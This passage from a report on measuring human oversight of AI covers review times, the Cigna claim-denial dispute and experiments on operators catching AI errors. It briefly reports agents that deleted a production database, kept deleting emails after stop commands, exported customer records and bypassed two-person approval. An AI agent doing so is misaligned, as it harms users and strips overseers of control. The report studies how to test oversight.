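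Many of the scores in that study were differences between two conditions, and differences are usually less reliable than the times they come from. Ranking operators by how much automation slows them down is therefore usually less reliable than ranking them by average reaction time. But averages can be unreliable too. In the air traffic task, Griffiths and colleagues found that 85% of the variation in response times was between occasions for the same student, and only 15% was between students.

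With those figures, a tester can estimate how reliable an average would be. If the variation within a person is random, the reliability of an average over *k* failures is

*k* × 0.153 / (1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.153).

For six failures, the reliability is 0.52, so almost half of the variation in students' averages would be noise. Many students would have fewer than six recorded times, because a missed conflict produces no reaction time. To reach 0.8, which testers often treat as a minimum for decisions about individuals, each student would need about 23 recorded times. The number will differ for other tasks, but a tester who has several reaction times per person can easily repeat the calculation.

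The 12-second effect of the more powerful automation emerged clearly nonetheless, because random variation largely cancels out over 102 students in each group.

### When the system acts faster than people can react

Everything so far assumes that a fast operator could meet the deadline. AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves on a user's computer or accounts, may leave no time to intervene. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 publicly documented incidents involving AI agents or simpler chatbots. One of their twelve categories, "no timely intervention", applied to 60 incidents. It covers failures that are visible but that nobody has a meaningful chance to stop before they take effect. In 54 of the 60, the agent led the task and the user only delegated it, approved steps or watched.

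That is 22% of the 242 incidents with highly autonomous agents, compared with about 1% of the 453 others. These shares cover incidents that reached the press and public databases, so they do not measure how often agents fail in this way. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from the size of such differences.

In one of these incidents, a coding agent on a routine task deleted a company's production database and all of its backups in about nine seconds. The usable budget may be much shorter than that, and could be zero, because someone who has handed a routine task to an agent may not be watching, and the data begin to disappear as soon as the command runs. The minimum in the UN regulation is only slightly longer than nine seconds, and the average driver in a simulator needs less than three, but the driver hears an alarm and the car keeps driving safely in the meantime.

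A quick reaction is also useless if the stop control does not work. Another user saw an agent start deleting the emails in their inbox and repeatedly told it from their phone to stop. The agent deleted more than 200 emails before the user reached a computer and ended the process there. A tester should measure the delay between the stop command and the system's halt, and subtract it from the operator's time budget. If a system takes 4 seconds to stop and the harm occurs after 5 seconds, the operator has 1 second to react.

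If even practised operators cannot respond in the time that remains, the organisation has to give them more time, as the UN regulation does by making the car keep driving. It could delay irreversible deletions, keep backups that the agent cannot reach, or make the agent wait for approval before any consequential step. Waiting for approval removes the deadline, so the operator's task becomes an ordinary review. In one of the incidents, an agent at a financial firm received a request that looked like routine administration and exported 45,000 customer records without needing approval.

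An approval step needs to be tested separately, because an agent may bypass it. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person approval normally required for production changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The approvers' reaction times made no difference because the request never reached them.

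## What time spent on review shows when there is no deadline

When an agent has to wait for approval before it acts, the operator can take as long as they like. The tester then measures review time, from the moment the operator opens an output to the moment they accept or reject it. A fast response can prevent harm when there is a deadline, but a very short review is a bad sign when there is none. It can show that the operator did not check the output, because nobody can find a fault in material they have not had time to read. A long review does not show that the operator checked the output well, since they may have looked in the wrong place, misunderstood what they saw or stepped away.

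### Setting a minimum review time

To use short reviews as evidence, the tester needs to know the shortest time in which an operator could take in the information the decision requires. The operator may not need everything on the screen. For example, a heart murmur usually repeats with every beat, so a physician might need to hear only five seconds of a 20-second recording.

The tester then times people who have shown that they did the reading or listening, such as colleagues who read a 600-word case summary and afterwards answer questions about it correctly. If the fastest of 20 such readers takes 80 seconds and the average is 150, the floor should be 80 seconds or a little less. With a floor of 150 seconds, the tester would wrongly conclude that about half of the careful readers had skipped the text.

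The floor applies mainly to acceptances. An operator can reasonably reject a report after three seconds if the first line names the wrong patient, but they have to read to the end before accepting it. Familiar material also takes less time, since someone who has seen the same form 50 times may only have to read the fields that change. A single short review could be due to a slip of the mouse, or the operator may have already read the document on paper, so a pattern over hundreds of reviews is much stronger evidence.

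If nobody recorded review times, dividing an operator's working hours by the number of outputs they handled still gives an upper limit on their average review time. If that limit is below the minimum time a proper check takes, the operator cannot have checked every output properly.

An organisation could also enforce the floor by locking the "approve" button until the time is up. But operators can open the output, answer an email and come back when the button unlocks, and the log will look the same as if they had read every word. Waiting may show up as a cluster of approvals just after the button unlocks. If 150 of 200 approvals under a 60-second lock come between 60 and 63 seconds, it is unlikely that all 150 reviews happened to finish in those three seconds. Operators who know that someone is looking for this pattern can avoid it by waiting a little longer.

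It therefore seems better to record review times without locking anything, and to investigate reviews that fall below the floor. This works only while operators have no reason to game the measure. Once managers discipline operators for short reviews, a silent floor has the same weakness as a lock, and the tester has to rely on planted errors to find out whether operators are checking.

### Cigna's claim reviews

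In a dispute over Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, the number of seconds doctors spent on each decision became evidence of rubber-stamping, or approving without checking. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system compared the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two did not match Cigna's list, the system marked the claim for denial and a company doctor signed off. In this report's terms, the doctor was the operator, and signing off meant accepting the system's output.

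In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 denials took ten seconds.

The reporters' other figures support a similar conclusion without relying on the 1.2 seconds. According to an internal spreadsheet, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Those months had 41 weekdays. If the doctor had spent eight hours of each weekday on nothing but these claims, each claim would have received less than ten seconds.

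Patients sued in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits but let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition continue. California law requires a licensed physician or other competent health professional to make denials on medical grounds. The judge reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. He also rejected the argument that a medical director makes the decision by pushing the button after an algorithm has made it. At this stage of a case, a court assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that the 1.2-second figure is correct.

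Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete", that PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied the allegation about review times and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It gives its fullest reply in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where its lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and say it would not support the plaintiffs' case even if it were correct. They argue that doctors could work efficiently because they relied on coverage policies that Cigna had already developed from the scientific literature.

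The second argument is about where to set the minimum review time. If a denial depends only on whether a diagnosis appears on a list, the doctor has very little to read. But Cigna also says its doctors approved denials after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. Nobody could do that for an individual claim in 1.2 seconds. Cigna's account is plausible only if the figure is wrong, or if doctors checked a rule once and applied it to a whole batch. In the second case, they had no chance to notice a patient who was an exception to the rule.

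No trial has yet tested the figure. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October 2026 to represent a wider class of patients, and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. The court had earlier scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

Even if the 1.2-second figure is accurate, it does not measure how many denials were wrong. A former Cigna executive who helped create PxDx told ProPublica that it identified claims the company had a right to deny. An independent reviewer overturned the denial of one $350 vitamin D test, but appeals can't provide an error rate because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Estimating the error rate would require reviewing the full patient files for a random sample of denials.

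Measuring review time can also make oversight worse if managers use it to set speed targets. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports the account of Debby Day, a doctor who reviewed claims for Cigna for nearly 15 years. She found files with the wrong name, body part or disease. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation, and Day corrected the file. She said that her managers did not want to hear about such mistakes and told her to work faster. This is one employee's account, but the problem is predictable, because a manager who sees only minutes per case cannot tell whether a reviewer is slow or careful.

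### Programmers checking an agent's code

The Cigna review times are so short that they leave little room for a proper check. Most reviews last long enough for the operator to have done some checking, so the tester has to ask whether more time goes with better checking. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied this in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) with 36 programmers, who each completed six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. Six rated themselves as beginners, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced.

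Of the six solutions the agent gave each programmer, two were correct, two contained a planted error that passed the automatic checks (a silent defect), and two contained a problem that made the checks fail and came with a comment exposing it (a visible failure). The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They moved on when the checks passed and they were satisfied with the solution.

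Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. One further task had no usable result. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not.

The success rate was low even though participants did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic checks in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 of these, the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code had to total members' charges and refunds, and its silent defect was that it ignored refunds. Rerunning an example without a refund, however many times, would not reveal this. A participant could find the defect immediately by entering a charge and an equal refund, because the total should be zero.

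In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those cases they did not realise what it meant. In another four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it, and Dissanayake and colleagues count these as unresolved. If participants had only had to give a verdict, those four would count as caught, and the catch rate would rise to about 45%.

Participants saw their results after the first three tasks. They resolved 28% of silent defects in those tasks and 51% in the next three. The share of participants who did extra checks stayed at about 92%, but they got better at recognising defects. More of their checks also seem to have addressed what the task required, although this increase was not statistically significant. Practice may also explain some of the improvement.

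A visible failure may have made people more alert for a short time. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is weak evidence that alertness fades so quickly.

### Pauses, eye movements and heartbeats

The researchers also looked for signs of careful checking that a computer could record automatically. The most promising was the share of time participants spent not typing, which was 62% on the defects they resolved and 43% on those they left unresolved. Keystrokes per minute and cursor speed did not distinguish the two. People type little while they are reading or thinking, so software that treats a still keyboard as idleness could penalise the better reviewers.

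But a pause does not show what the person is doing. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 other AI users, one of whom described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. An employer who rewarded pauses, like one who enforced a minimum time, could not tell from the time alone whether people were reviewing the work.

Smart glasses recorded where participants looked. Over all tasks, people made 147 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per minute when they resolved a defect and 167 when they did not. But the 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute on the task where they succeeded. The first comparison mixes people who move their eyes differently, while the second compares each person with themselves. An employer who used the overall pattern to monitor individuals could therefore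 flag the wrong reviews.

Heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch did not reliably differ between resolved and unresolved defects, or between correct and faulty code. Signs of physical arousal declined over the session, perhaps because participants were getting used to the laboratory. These measures were averages over whole tasks, so they could have missed a brief reaction when someone spotted a fault.

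### Confidence and thoroughness ratings

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met all the requirements, and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions. The two ratings had different uses.

Confidence ratings were nearly useless for finding missed defects. Participants gave a 4 or 5 for 34 (79%) of the 43 silent defects they failed to resolve, so an employer who rechecked only the work that operators felt unsure about would have left most of these defects in place. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when participants had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Seeing their results helped little, and the averages in the second round were 4.22 and 3.94.

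Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat informative, averaging 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for unresolved ones. When participants rated themselves higher than usual, they also tended to have spent longer and run the code more often, but both correlations were weak (0.26 and 0.16). The 16 people who resolved one defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher on the one they resolved.

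This held only when each participant's ratings were compared with their own other ratings. Participants who generally rated themselves high did not spend significantly longer or test significantly more than those who rated themselves low, perhaps because people use the scale differently. A tester could recheck the outputs for which an operator's rating fell below that operator's own average, but should not use the ratings to rank operators.

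The ratings also came after the work, and someone who has just found and repaired a hidden defect has good reason to feel thorough. The rating may therefore partly reflect that success rather than the care that led to it. To separate the two, the tester could also ask for thoroughness ratings on correct outputs, where there is no defect to find, and see whether operators checked more when they rated themselves higher than usual.

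### Whether longer reviews catch more errors

The gap between 10.8 and 5.8 minutes looks like strong evidence that spending longer helps. There are several other possible explanations.

The experiment timed participants until they finished the task. Those who found a defect still had to fix it and test the result, while those who missed it could move on, so some of the extra five minutes came after they had found the defect. Multiplying the average times by the shares spent typing suggests that participants typed for about 4.1 minutes on resolved defects and 3.3 minutes on unresolved ones, so typing accounts for less than a minute of the gap. But participants could also ask the agent to make the repair and wait without typing, so typing time does not show how long repairs took.

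Suspicion can also lengthen a review. An operator who notices something odd after two minutes has a reason to continue for another eight, whereas one who notices nothing stops. Making the second operator stay for ten minutes might not help, because they would not know what to look for.

Harder tasks also usually take longer, which can distort the comparison in either direction. The results for the six tasks let us check this.

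| Task | Silent defects resolved | Mean time (minutes) | Mean confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | 1 of 12 | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| Build attendance lists | 3 of 12 | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Find the status of equipment | 4 of 12 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| Order a waiting list | 5 of 11 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Merge duplicate tags | 6 of 12 | 10.1 | 3.8 |
| Total charges and refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 | 4.5 |

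Participants resolved the most defects in the task that took them the least time. If every review had lasted the average time for its task, the resolved defects would have taken 7.5 minutes on average and the unresolved ones 8.0. Differences between the tasks therefore don't explain why resolved defects took longer, and if anything they hide part of the gap. They are still a reason for managers not to compare review times across different kinds of work, because the class-time task took more than two minutes longer than the billing task and almost everyone got it wrong.

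Skill also complicates the link between review time and accuracy. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%. Suppose that in another workplace, experts need two minutes to catch 90% of errors and novices need five minutes to catch 50%. Longer reviews would then catch a smaller share of errors, even if each person did better when they took more time than usual. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, longer tasks were still associated with success in a statistical model that allowed for repeated results from the same person, so differences in skill probably don't fully explain the association. The task times in that model still included time spent on repairs.

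### What happens when the clock stops at the verdict

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) avoided the repair problem in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* by asking participants only to judge whether a web-browsing agent's answers were correct. Each question required the agent to visit several pages, and timing stopped when the participant submitted "yes" or "no".

In the main experiment, 12 employees of a large technology company each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They judged four answers using a copy of the agent's original display, a long record of its actions with screenshots. They judged the other four using a new display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages and averages.

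| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Correct answers rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean review time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s |
| Mean review time, wrong answers caught | 271 s | 230 s |
| Mean review time, wrong answers missed | 252 s | 234 s |
| Mean confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

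With the original display, participants took 19 seconds (8%) longer on errors they caught than on errors they missed. With the new display, they took 4 seconds less on the errors they caught. In the programming experiment, by contrast, resolved defects took 86% longer. The difference between the two experiments fits the idea that much of that extra time came after the defect was found.

The comparison is inconclusive, though, because the 19-second difference rests on 24 judgements, and the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between about 50 seconds shorter and 90 seconds longer. Participants also had a soft limit of five minutes, at which point a timer turned red and the experimenter might remind them to finish. The limit probably shortened some long reviews and made the times more alike. Judging a web search is also a different task from checking code.

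Participants caught errors 41 seconds sooner with the new display, although the confidence interval for this effect includes zero. They didn't catch more errors, and their accuracy rose slightly only because they rejected two fewer correct answers. They were also more confident when they missed an error. A company that looked only at review times and confidence would have concluded that the new display improved oversight. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed to the false confidence, because some of the marks were wrong.

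Participants often checked the parts of an answer that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Spending another minute on the arithmetic would have lengthened the review without improving it.

An earlier study in the same paper, also with 12 people, compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. The results for wrong answers follow.

| Summary | Judgements that were right | Mean time |
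|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 427 s |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 294 s |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 542 s |

Participants were most accurate with the summary that took them longest, but they were more accurate with the quickest one than with the flowchart, so ranking the three by time would not have ranked them by accuracy. Each summary had its own questions, so the differences may come from the questions as much as from the summaries. The times also included thinking aloud and writing explanations.

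### A design that separates time from quality

To find out whether more time improves checking, a tester has to control the time, not just record it. In one design, operators review a mixture of correct and faulty outputs, and the tester randomly assigns each review a length of two, four or eight minutes. When the time is up, the output disappears and the operator must accept or reject it. Every operator works at all three lengths, and every output appears equally often at each, so neither the operators' skill nor the outputs' difficulty can explain a difference in results between the lengths. The operator gives a verdict and marks any fault before starting a repair, which the tester times separately.

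If the catch rate is 40% after two minutes, 60% after four and 61% after eight, while the false-rejection rate stays the same, then extending review from two minutes to four is worthwhile but extending it to eight is not. If the catch rate stays at 40% throughout, the operators lack knowledge or a good method, and more time will not help. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% takes roughly 100 independent judgements of faulty outputs at each time limit.

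People adjust their speed to the time they have, so the tester should add a fourth condition with no time limit, in which operators stop when they are satisfied. If these operators stop after three minutes on average, and those given four minutes or more catch many more errors, the operators without a limit are ending their reviews too early.

A tester who cannot run such an experiment can still record when the operator first identifies the fault, for instance when they mark a line of code or name the problem in a message. This is a better measure than total review time because it excludes the repair. Missed errors have no identification time, so the tester should plot the share of errors found against minutes of review, as with reaction times. The curve shows how many errors operators find after the first few minutes, but only for operators who chose to keep reviewing.

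## Asking operators whether they noticed the failure

A physician who rejects a wrong heart-sound label may have heard the murmur or may only have distrusted a noisy recording. The verdict and review time do not distinguish these cases, so a tester can ask the physician for a recognition report.

### Noticing and acting

Suppose physicians at each of two clinics check 50 recordings with wrong labels and catch 30 of the errors. The table divides each clinic's 50 errors by what the physicians did and what they noticed.

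| | Rejected the label | Accepted the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Noticed the murmur** | Recognised fault: 28 in Clinic C, 22 in Clinic D | Seen but not acted on: 2 in Clinic C, 12 in Clinic D |
| **Did not notice it** | Lucky or habitual rejection: 2 in Clinic C, 8 in Clinic D | Missed fault: 18 in Clinic C, 8 in Clinic D |

Both clinics have a catch rate of 60%, but they need different remedies. Clinic C's physicians rarely accept the label after hearing a murmur, so they need training or better recordings. Clinic D's physicians heard the murmur in 12 of the 20 cases where they accepted the label, so the clinic should find out why they deferred to the software in those cases. Clinic D's catch rate is also fragile, because 8 of its 30 catches were accidental.

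Some of the tests described earlier ask operators to name the fault when they reject an output, which identifies the accidental catches. This gives no information about accepted outputs, so it cannot separate the 12 murmurs that Clinic D's physicians heard and let pass from the 8 they never heard. Separating them requires asking the physicians what they noticed. In the programming experiment, participants also recognised four hidden defects but failed to fix them.

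The table relies on operators' reports, and operators have motives to misreport. A physician who heard a murmur and let the label stand may prefer to say they heard nothing, since ignoring a fault looks worse than missing one. A physician who rejected a label by luck may claim to have noticed the fault. Both kinds of false report hide the cases that the tester most wants to find. It probably helps if someone other than the operator's manager asks the questions, and if the answers have no consequences for the operator.

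### Physicians with failing software

Schlicker and colleagues proposed the two success standards in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, an experiment that recorded both how participants behaved and whether they reported noticing the failure. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year students, judged 40 heart sounds with the help of an AI whose accuracy fell from 90% in the first block to 60% in the second, 50% in the third and zero in the last.

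Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% to 58%. Their unassisted accuracy held steady, so harder recordings don't explain the drop. Only 12.5% of participants reported the decline unprompted, and 37.5% did so when asked.

The two success standards lead to opposite conclusions. Under the system-alone standard, which compares participants with what the AI would have scored without them, participants looked better as the system got worse. They failed in the first block, where the AI alone would have scored 90%. That score then fell to 60%, 50% and 0%. An accuracy of 58% is far above 0%, but anyone who correctly disagreed with the AI even once would also have beaten 0%.

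The unassisted standard became harder to meet because participants' accuracy with the AI fell by 23 percentage points while the baseline stayed the same. In the last block, they could meet it only if their unassisted accuracy was 58% or lower, which would be little better than guessing between two labels. This is the more worrying comparison for a hospital, because patients would have been better off if the AI had been switched off before the last block.

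Every correct answer in the last block contradicted the AI, so participants rejected its output at least 58% of the time. Their behaviour therefore showed more detection than their reports did, but most of them may not have realised the AI was failing. If participants had rejected 58% of wrong labels and 16% of correct ones throughout the experiment, with two possible labels, their accuracy would have been 81% in the first block, 74% in the second, 71% in the third and 58% in the last. The first and last figures match the real results, even though these hypothetical participants never became more suspicious. They judged each recording separately, and their accuracy fell because the share of wrong labels rose.

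Recognising a wrong label is therefore different from recognising that a system has deteriorated. The imaginary participants would reject about 2 labels in 10 in the first block and about 6 in 10 in the last. Anyone who kept a tally would notice the change, but a person concentrating on the next recording might not. Testers who ask only about the decline will underestimate how many wrong labels operators recognised. If they count only rejections, they will overestimate how many operators would have raised an alarm.

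In a "cognitive forcing" condition, participants had to make their own assessment independently of the AI's. This took longer and did not improve their oversight. Schlicker and colleagues note the result might differ in more realistic settings, for instance where physicians have several tasks at once, know more about the patient or have had training that clearly defines their role as overseers. They also suggest that independent assessments could help physicians keep their diagnostic skills, which the experiment did not test.

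### Missing what is in plain view

Many operators who say they didn't notice a failure are reporting accurately. People often miss something unexpected in plain view when their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known experiment, people counted passes between basketball players while a person in a gorilla suit or a woman with an umbrella walked through the game. They missed the intruder 46% of the time.

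*The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* (Wulff and Thomas, 2021) reviews studies in which expertise offered limited protection against missing the unexpected. When radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, 83% missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. The gorilla had no medical significance, but experts also missed things that were relevant to their work. In one study, 61% of military personnel who monitored security camera footage missed a woman who put down a suspicious package and looked into the camera, as did 50% of novices. In a simulated traffic stop with a gun on the dashboard, experienced police officers noticed the gun more often than trainees did, but only 67% of them saw it.

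Eye tracking can show that an operator never looked at the fault, but it cannot show that they noticed it, so it cannot settle whether their report is true. Wulff and Thomas describe studies in which people busy with another task were as likely to look at or near the unexpected object as people who were not.

People might also see something and forget it before anyone asks. To test this, one experiment stopped the basketball video while the woman with the umbrella was still on screen. Only 7% of viewers reported her, compared with 34% of those who watched until she had left. This is the opposite of what we would expect if viewers were forgetting her, but the second group also saw her for longer, which may explain the difference. In another experiment, researchers interrupted people immediately after an unexpected object appeared. Although the researchers had warned them to expect one, 13%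 still could not report it. Asking promptly is sensible, but it will not eliminate all misses.

### Saying "no" after seeing something

Other operators take in some information about the failure but say they noticed nothing. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) tested how common this is in five experiments with about 25,000 people (*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*). In the first, people saw a cross for a fifth of a second and judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared with the cross, at the edge of the display. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual that was not there on previous trials, 28.6% of the 374 participants said no.

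Participants then learned that there had been a red line and were asked whether it was on the left or the right. Of the people who had just denied noticing anything, 63.6% chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a later experiment, even the 204 people who were "highly confident" that they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group, scoring the equivalent of about 60%. The 601 who were moderately confident did not, so confidence in a denial is a poor guide to whether it is true.

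If everyone who said no had either seen the line or guessed, about 27% of them had seen it, because 27% plus half of the remaining 73% is about 63.6%, the share who chose the correct side. These people who said no but saw the line make up 8% of all participants. But a few people who said yes chose the wrong side and may not have seen the line. Across all participants, 87.4% chose correctly, which by the same reasoning means that about 75% saw the line, compared with the 71% who said they had noticed something. The yes-or-no question was wrong about some individuals, but its estimate for the group was only about four points too low.

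This calculation treats seeing as all or nothing. Nartker and colleagues argue that seeing comes in degrees and that inattention weakens it without abolishing it, so they measure it with d′. They also calculated the criterion, which here is how much evidence people need before they say "yes, I noticed". The criterion was positive in all three experiments where it could be calculated, meaning that people leaned towards "no". Nartker and colleagues suggest that people may be unsure of what they saw, fear having to describe it, or worry that a "yes" would show they had neglected the task.

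The last of these reasons may not apply to an overseer, whose task is to notice failures. An operator might instead lean towards "yes" to avoid looking careless. Operators' answers should still depend on their criterion for saying "yes" as well as on what they saw, but the direction of the bias might differ.

The hidden knowledge can also be very slight. In the largest experiment, an orange or green shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges. The 2,339 people who denied noticing the shape still did better than chance when asked about its colour and form, but their scores were equivalent to only about 52% and 55% correct. They could not say which side of the screen it had been on. An operator who knew so little about a fault could hardly have corrected it.

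Smaller studies can easily miss effects of this size. *Now or never* (Wood and Simons, 2019) used a similar task and asked people to pick the unexpected object's shape from a list. Those who had reported nothing new were right 8% to 10% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. This does not contradict the larger study, because that group had only about 180 people and choosing among so many shapes is harder than choosing between two. On a two-way choice, a tester needs about 780 people who deny noticing to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true score of 55% from guessing. For a true score of 64%, about 100 are enough.

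### Saying "yes" after seeing nothing

The question itself can also produce a false "yes". Wulff and Thomas explain that research on eyewitnesses has found that people readily report inaccurate information in response to leading questions, and that repeated questioning makes them more confident in the details they repeat. "When did you notice that the software had started to fail?" is a leading question because it reveals that the software failed and presupposes that the operator noticed.

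Even neutral questions produce some false reports. Nartker and colleagues asked some participants the same question without showing them an extra object. In the largest experiment, 7.2% of these participants said they had noticed one. Without such a comparison group, a tester would accept every "yes" as true.

This matters for the heart-sound experiment, where three times as many participants reported the decline when asked as had done so unprompted. The question may have reminded them of something they had noticed but not thought worth mentioning, or it may have suggested the answer. The tester can estimate the share of genuine reports with

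(yes after a failure − yes without a failure) / (1 − yes without a failure).

If 7% of participants would report a decline in software that had not changed, then when 37.5% report one, about 33% really noticed it. If 25% would do so, only 17% really noticed. Physicians may well be more willing to agree that software got worse than members of the public are to report a shape that was not there, so a tester should measure the rate of false reports instead of taking it from another study.

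People who noticed nothing still favour some answers over others when they guess. In one of the experiments with a coloured line, 78% of those who saw no line guessed that it had been blue. If every line had been blue, these people would have appeared to know its colour. Researchers can avoid this mistake by randomly varying the correct answer and comparing it with the guesses of people who saw no failure.

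### A procedure for asking

These findings suggest asking the questions in a fixed order, from those that reveal the least about what happened to those that reveal the most. Each question appears on its own screen, and the operator cannot go back to change an earlier answer.

1. **Open question.** "Is there anything about the software's performance in this session that you would tell a colleague?" This comes closest to whether the operator would have raised the alarm in ordinary work, because it does not mention a failure. It will miss people who noticed something but thought it too minor to mention.
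2. **Prompted question.** "Did the software's accuracy get better, get worse or stay the same?" Offering all three answers avoids suggesting that it got worse. To ask about a single error, the tester can play a recording again and ask whether the operator thought at the time that its label was right or wrong.
3. **Forced choice.** "One of these two recordings had a wrong label. Which one?" Operators who are unsure have to guess. The tester randomly varies which recording of the pair has the wrong label in the test, so that a general preference for one of them does not look like knowledge.
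4. **Confidence.** After each answer except the first, the operator rates how sure they are.

A control group works through the same session without the failure and answers the same questions. Their forced choice has no correct answer, but it shows which recording people prefer when no failure has occurred.

Researchers should ask the prompted question only once. Some use a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether people noticed anything strange and then whether they could guess what had changed. Nartker and colleagues point out that people may be reluctant to take back their first answer, so their later denials add little information. Asking people to choose between two options avoids this problem because they can't answer with another "no".

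If operators say they noticed the failure, a tester can ask about details to check whether the report is plausible. Wood and Simons asked people to mark where they first saw an object that crossed the screen. In their first experiment, 81% of the people who noticed the object placed it on the side where it had appeared, compared with 48% of those who did not notice it and 33% of those who were shown no object. A tester could similarly ask operators to mark on a timeline when the software began to fail.

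How strictly to apply such a check is a matter of judgement. In that experiment, Wood and Simons counted people as having noticed the object only if they said so and could name its shape or colour. Nartker and colleagues object to treating everyone who fails such a test as blind to the object, since a person can see something without being able to describe it. The strict rule seems reasonable if the operator has to correct the fault alone, because they must know what is wrong. If they only have to call a colleague, a vague sense that something is wrong may be enough.

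Suppose 60 operators experience a failure and 60 controls do not, with these results.

| | Failure | No failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a decline unprompted | 6 (10%) | 0 |
| Reported a decline when asked | 30 (50%) | 9 (15%) |
| Chose correctly after not reporting a decline | 18 of 30 (60%) | No correct answer |

The correction above reduces the 50% to 41%. The two prompted rates give a d′ of 1.04 and a criterion of 0.52, so the operators as a group had some ability to recognise the decline but leaned towards not reporting it. With only 30 people, the true figure behind the 60% on the forced choice could lie anywhere between about 41% and 77%, so they may all have been guessing rather than drawing on knowledge they didn't report.

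The procedure assesses groups rather than individuals, because an operator who saw nothing has a 50% chance of choosing correctly, and one who saw the fault may press the wrong button. The tester cannot repeat the test to get more answers from the same operator, because each operator can meet a first failure only once. Operators expect ordinary planted errors, so the tester can ask about those after every output. This provides enough answers to score one person, but it may also make operators check more carefully than they otherwise would.

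Experiments on inattentional blindness also cover only part of an overseer's job. A red line is obvious to anyone who attends to it, but a physician can hear a murmur clearly and not realise that it contradicts the label. The tester should therefore ask separately whether the physician heard an extra sound and whether they thought the label was wrong. A physician who heard the sound but didn't think the label was wrong needs training in what murmurs mean rather than a louder recording.

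### Confidence ratings

A confidence rating is another report by operators about themselves, in this case about how likely their verdict is to be right. It can be good or bad in two separate ways, which Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, define. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: an operator who is 75% confident in each of many verdicts should be right about 75% of the time. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. ("Metacognition" means monitoring one's own thinking.)

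One measure of metacognitive sensitivity is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if confidence carries no information about whether a verdict is right, and 1 if every right verdict received a higher rating than every wrong one. To measure calibration, the tester can group verdicts by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of verdicts in its group. The next table compares two invented operators.

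| | Operator D | Operator E |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were right, of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Confidence when right | 80% | 99% |
| Confidence when wrong | 80% | 90% |
| Average calibration error | 0 points | 18.8 points |
| Metacognitive sensitivity | 0.5 | 1 |

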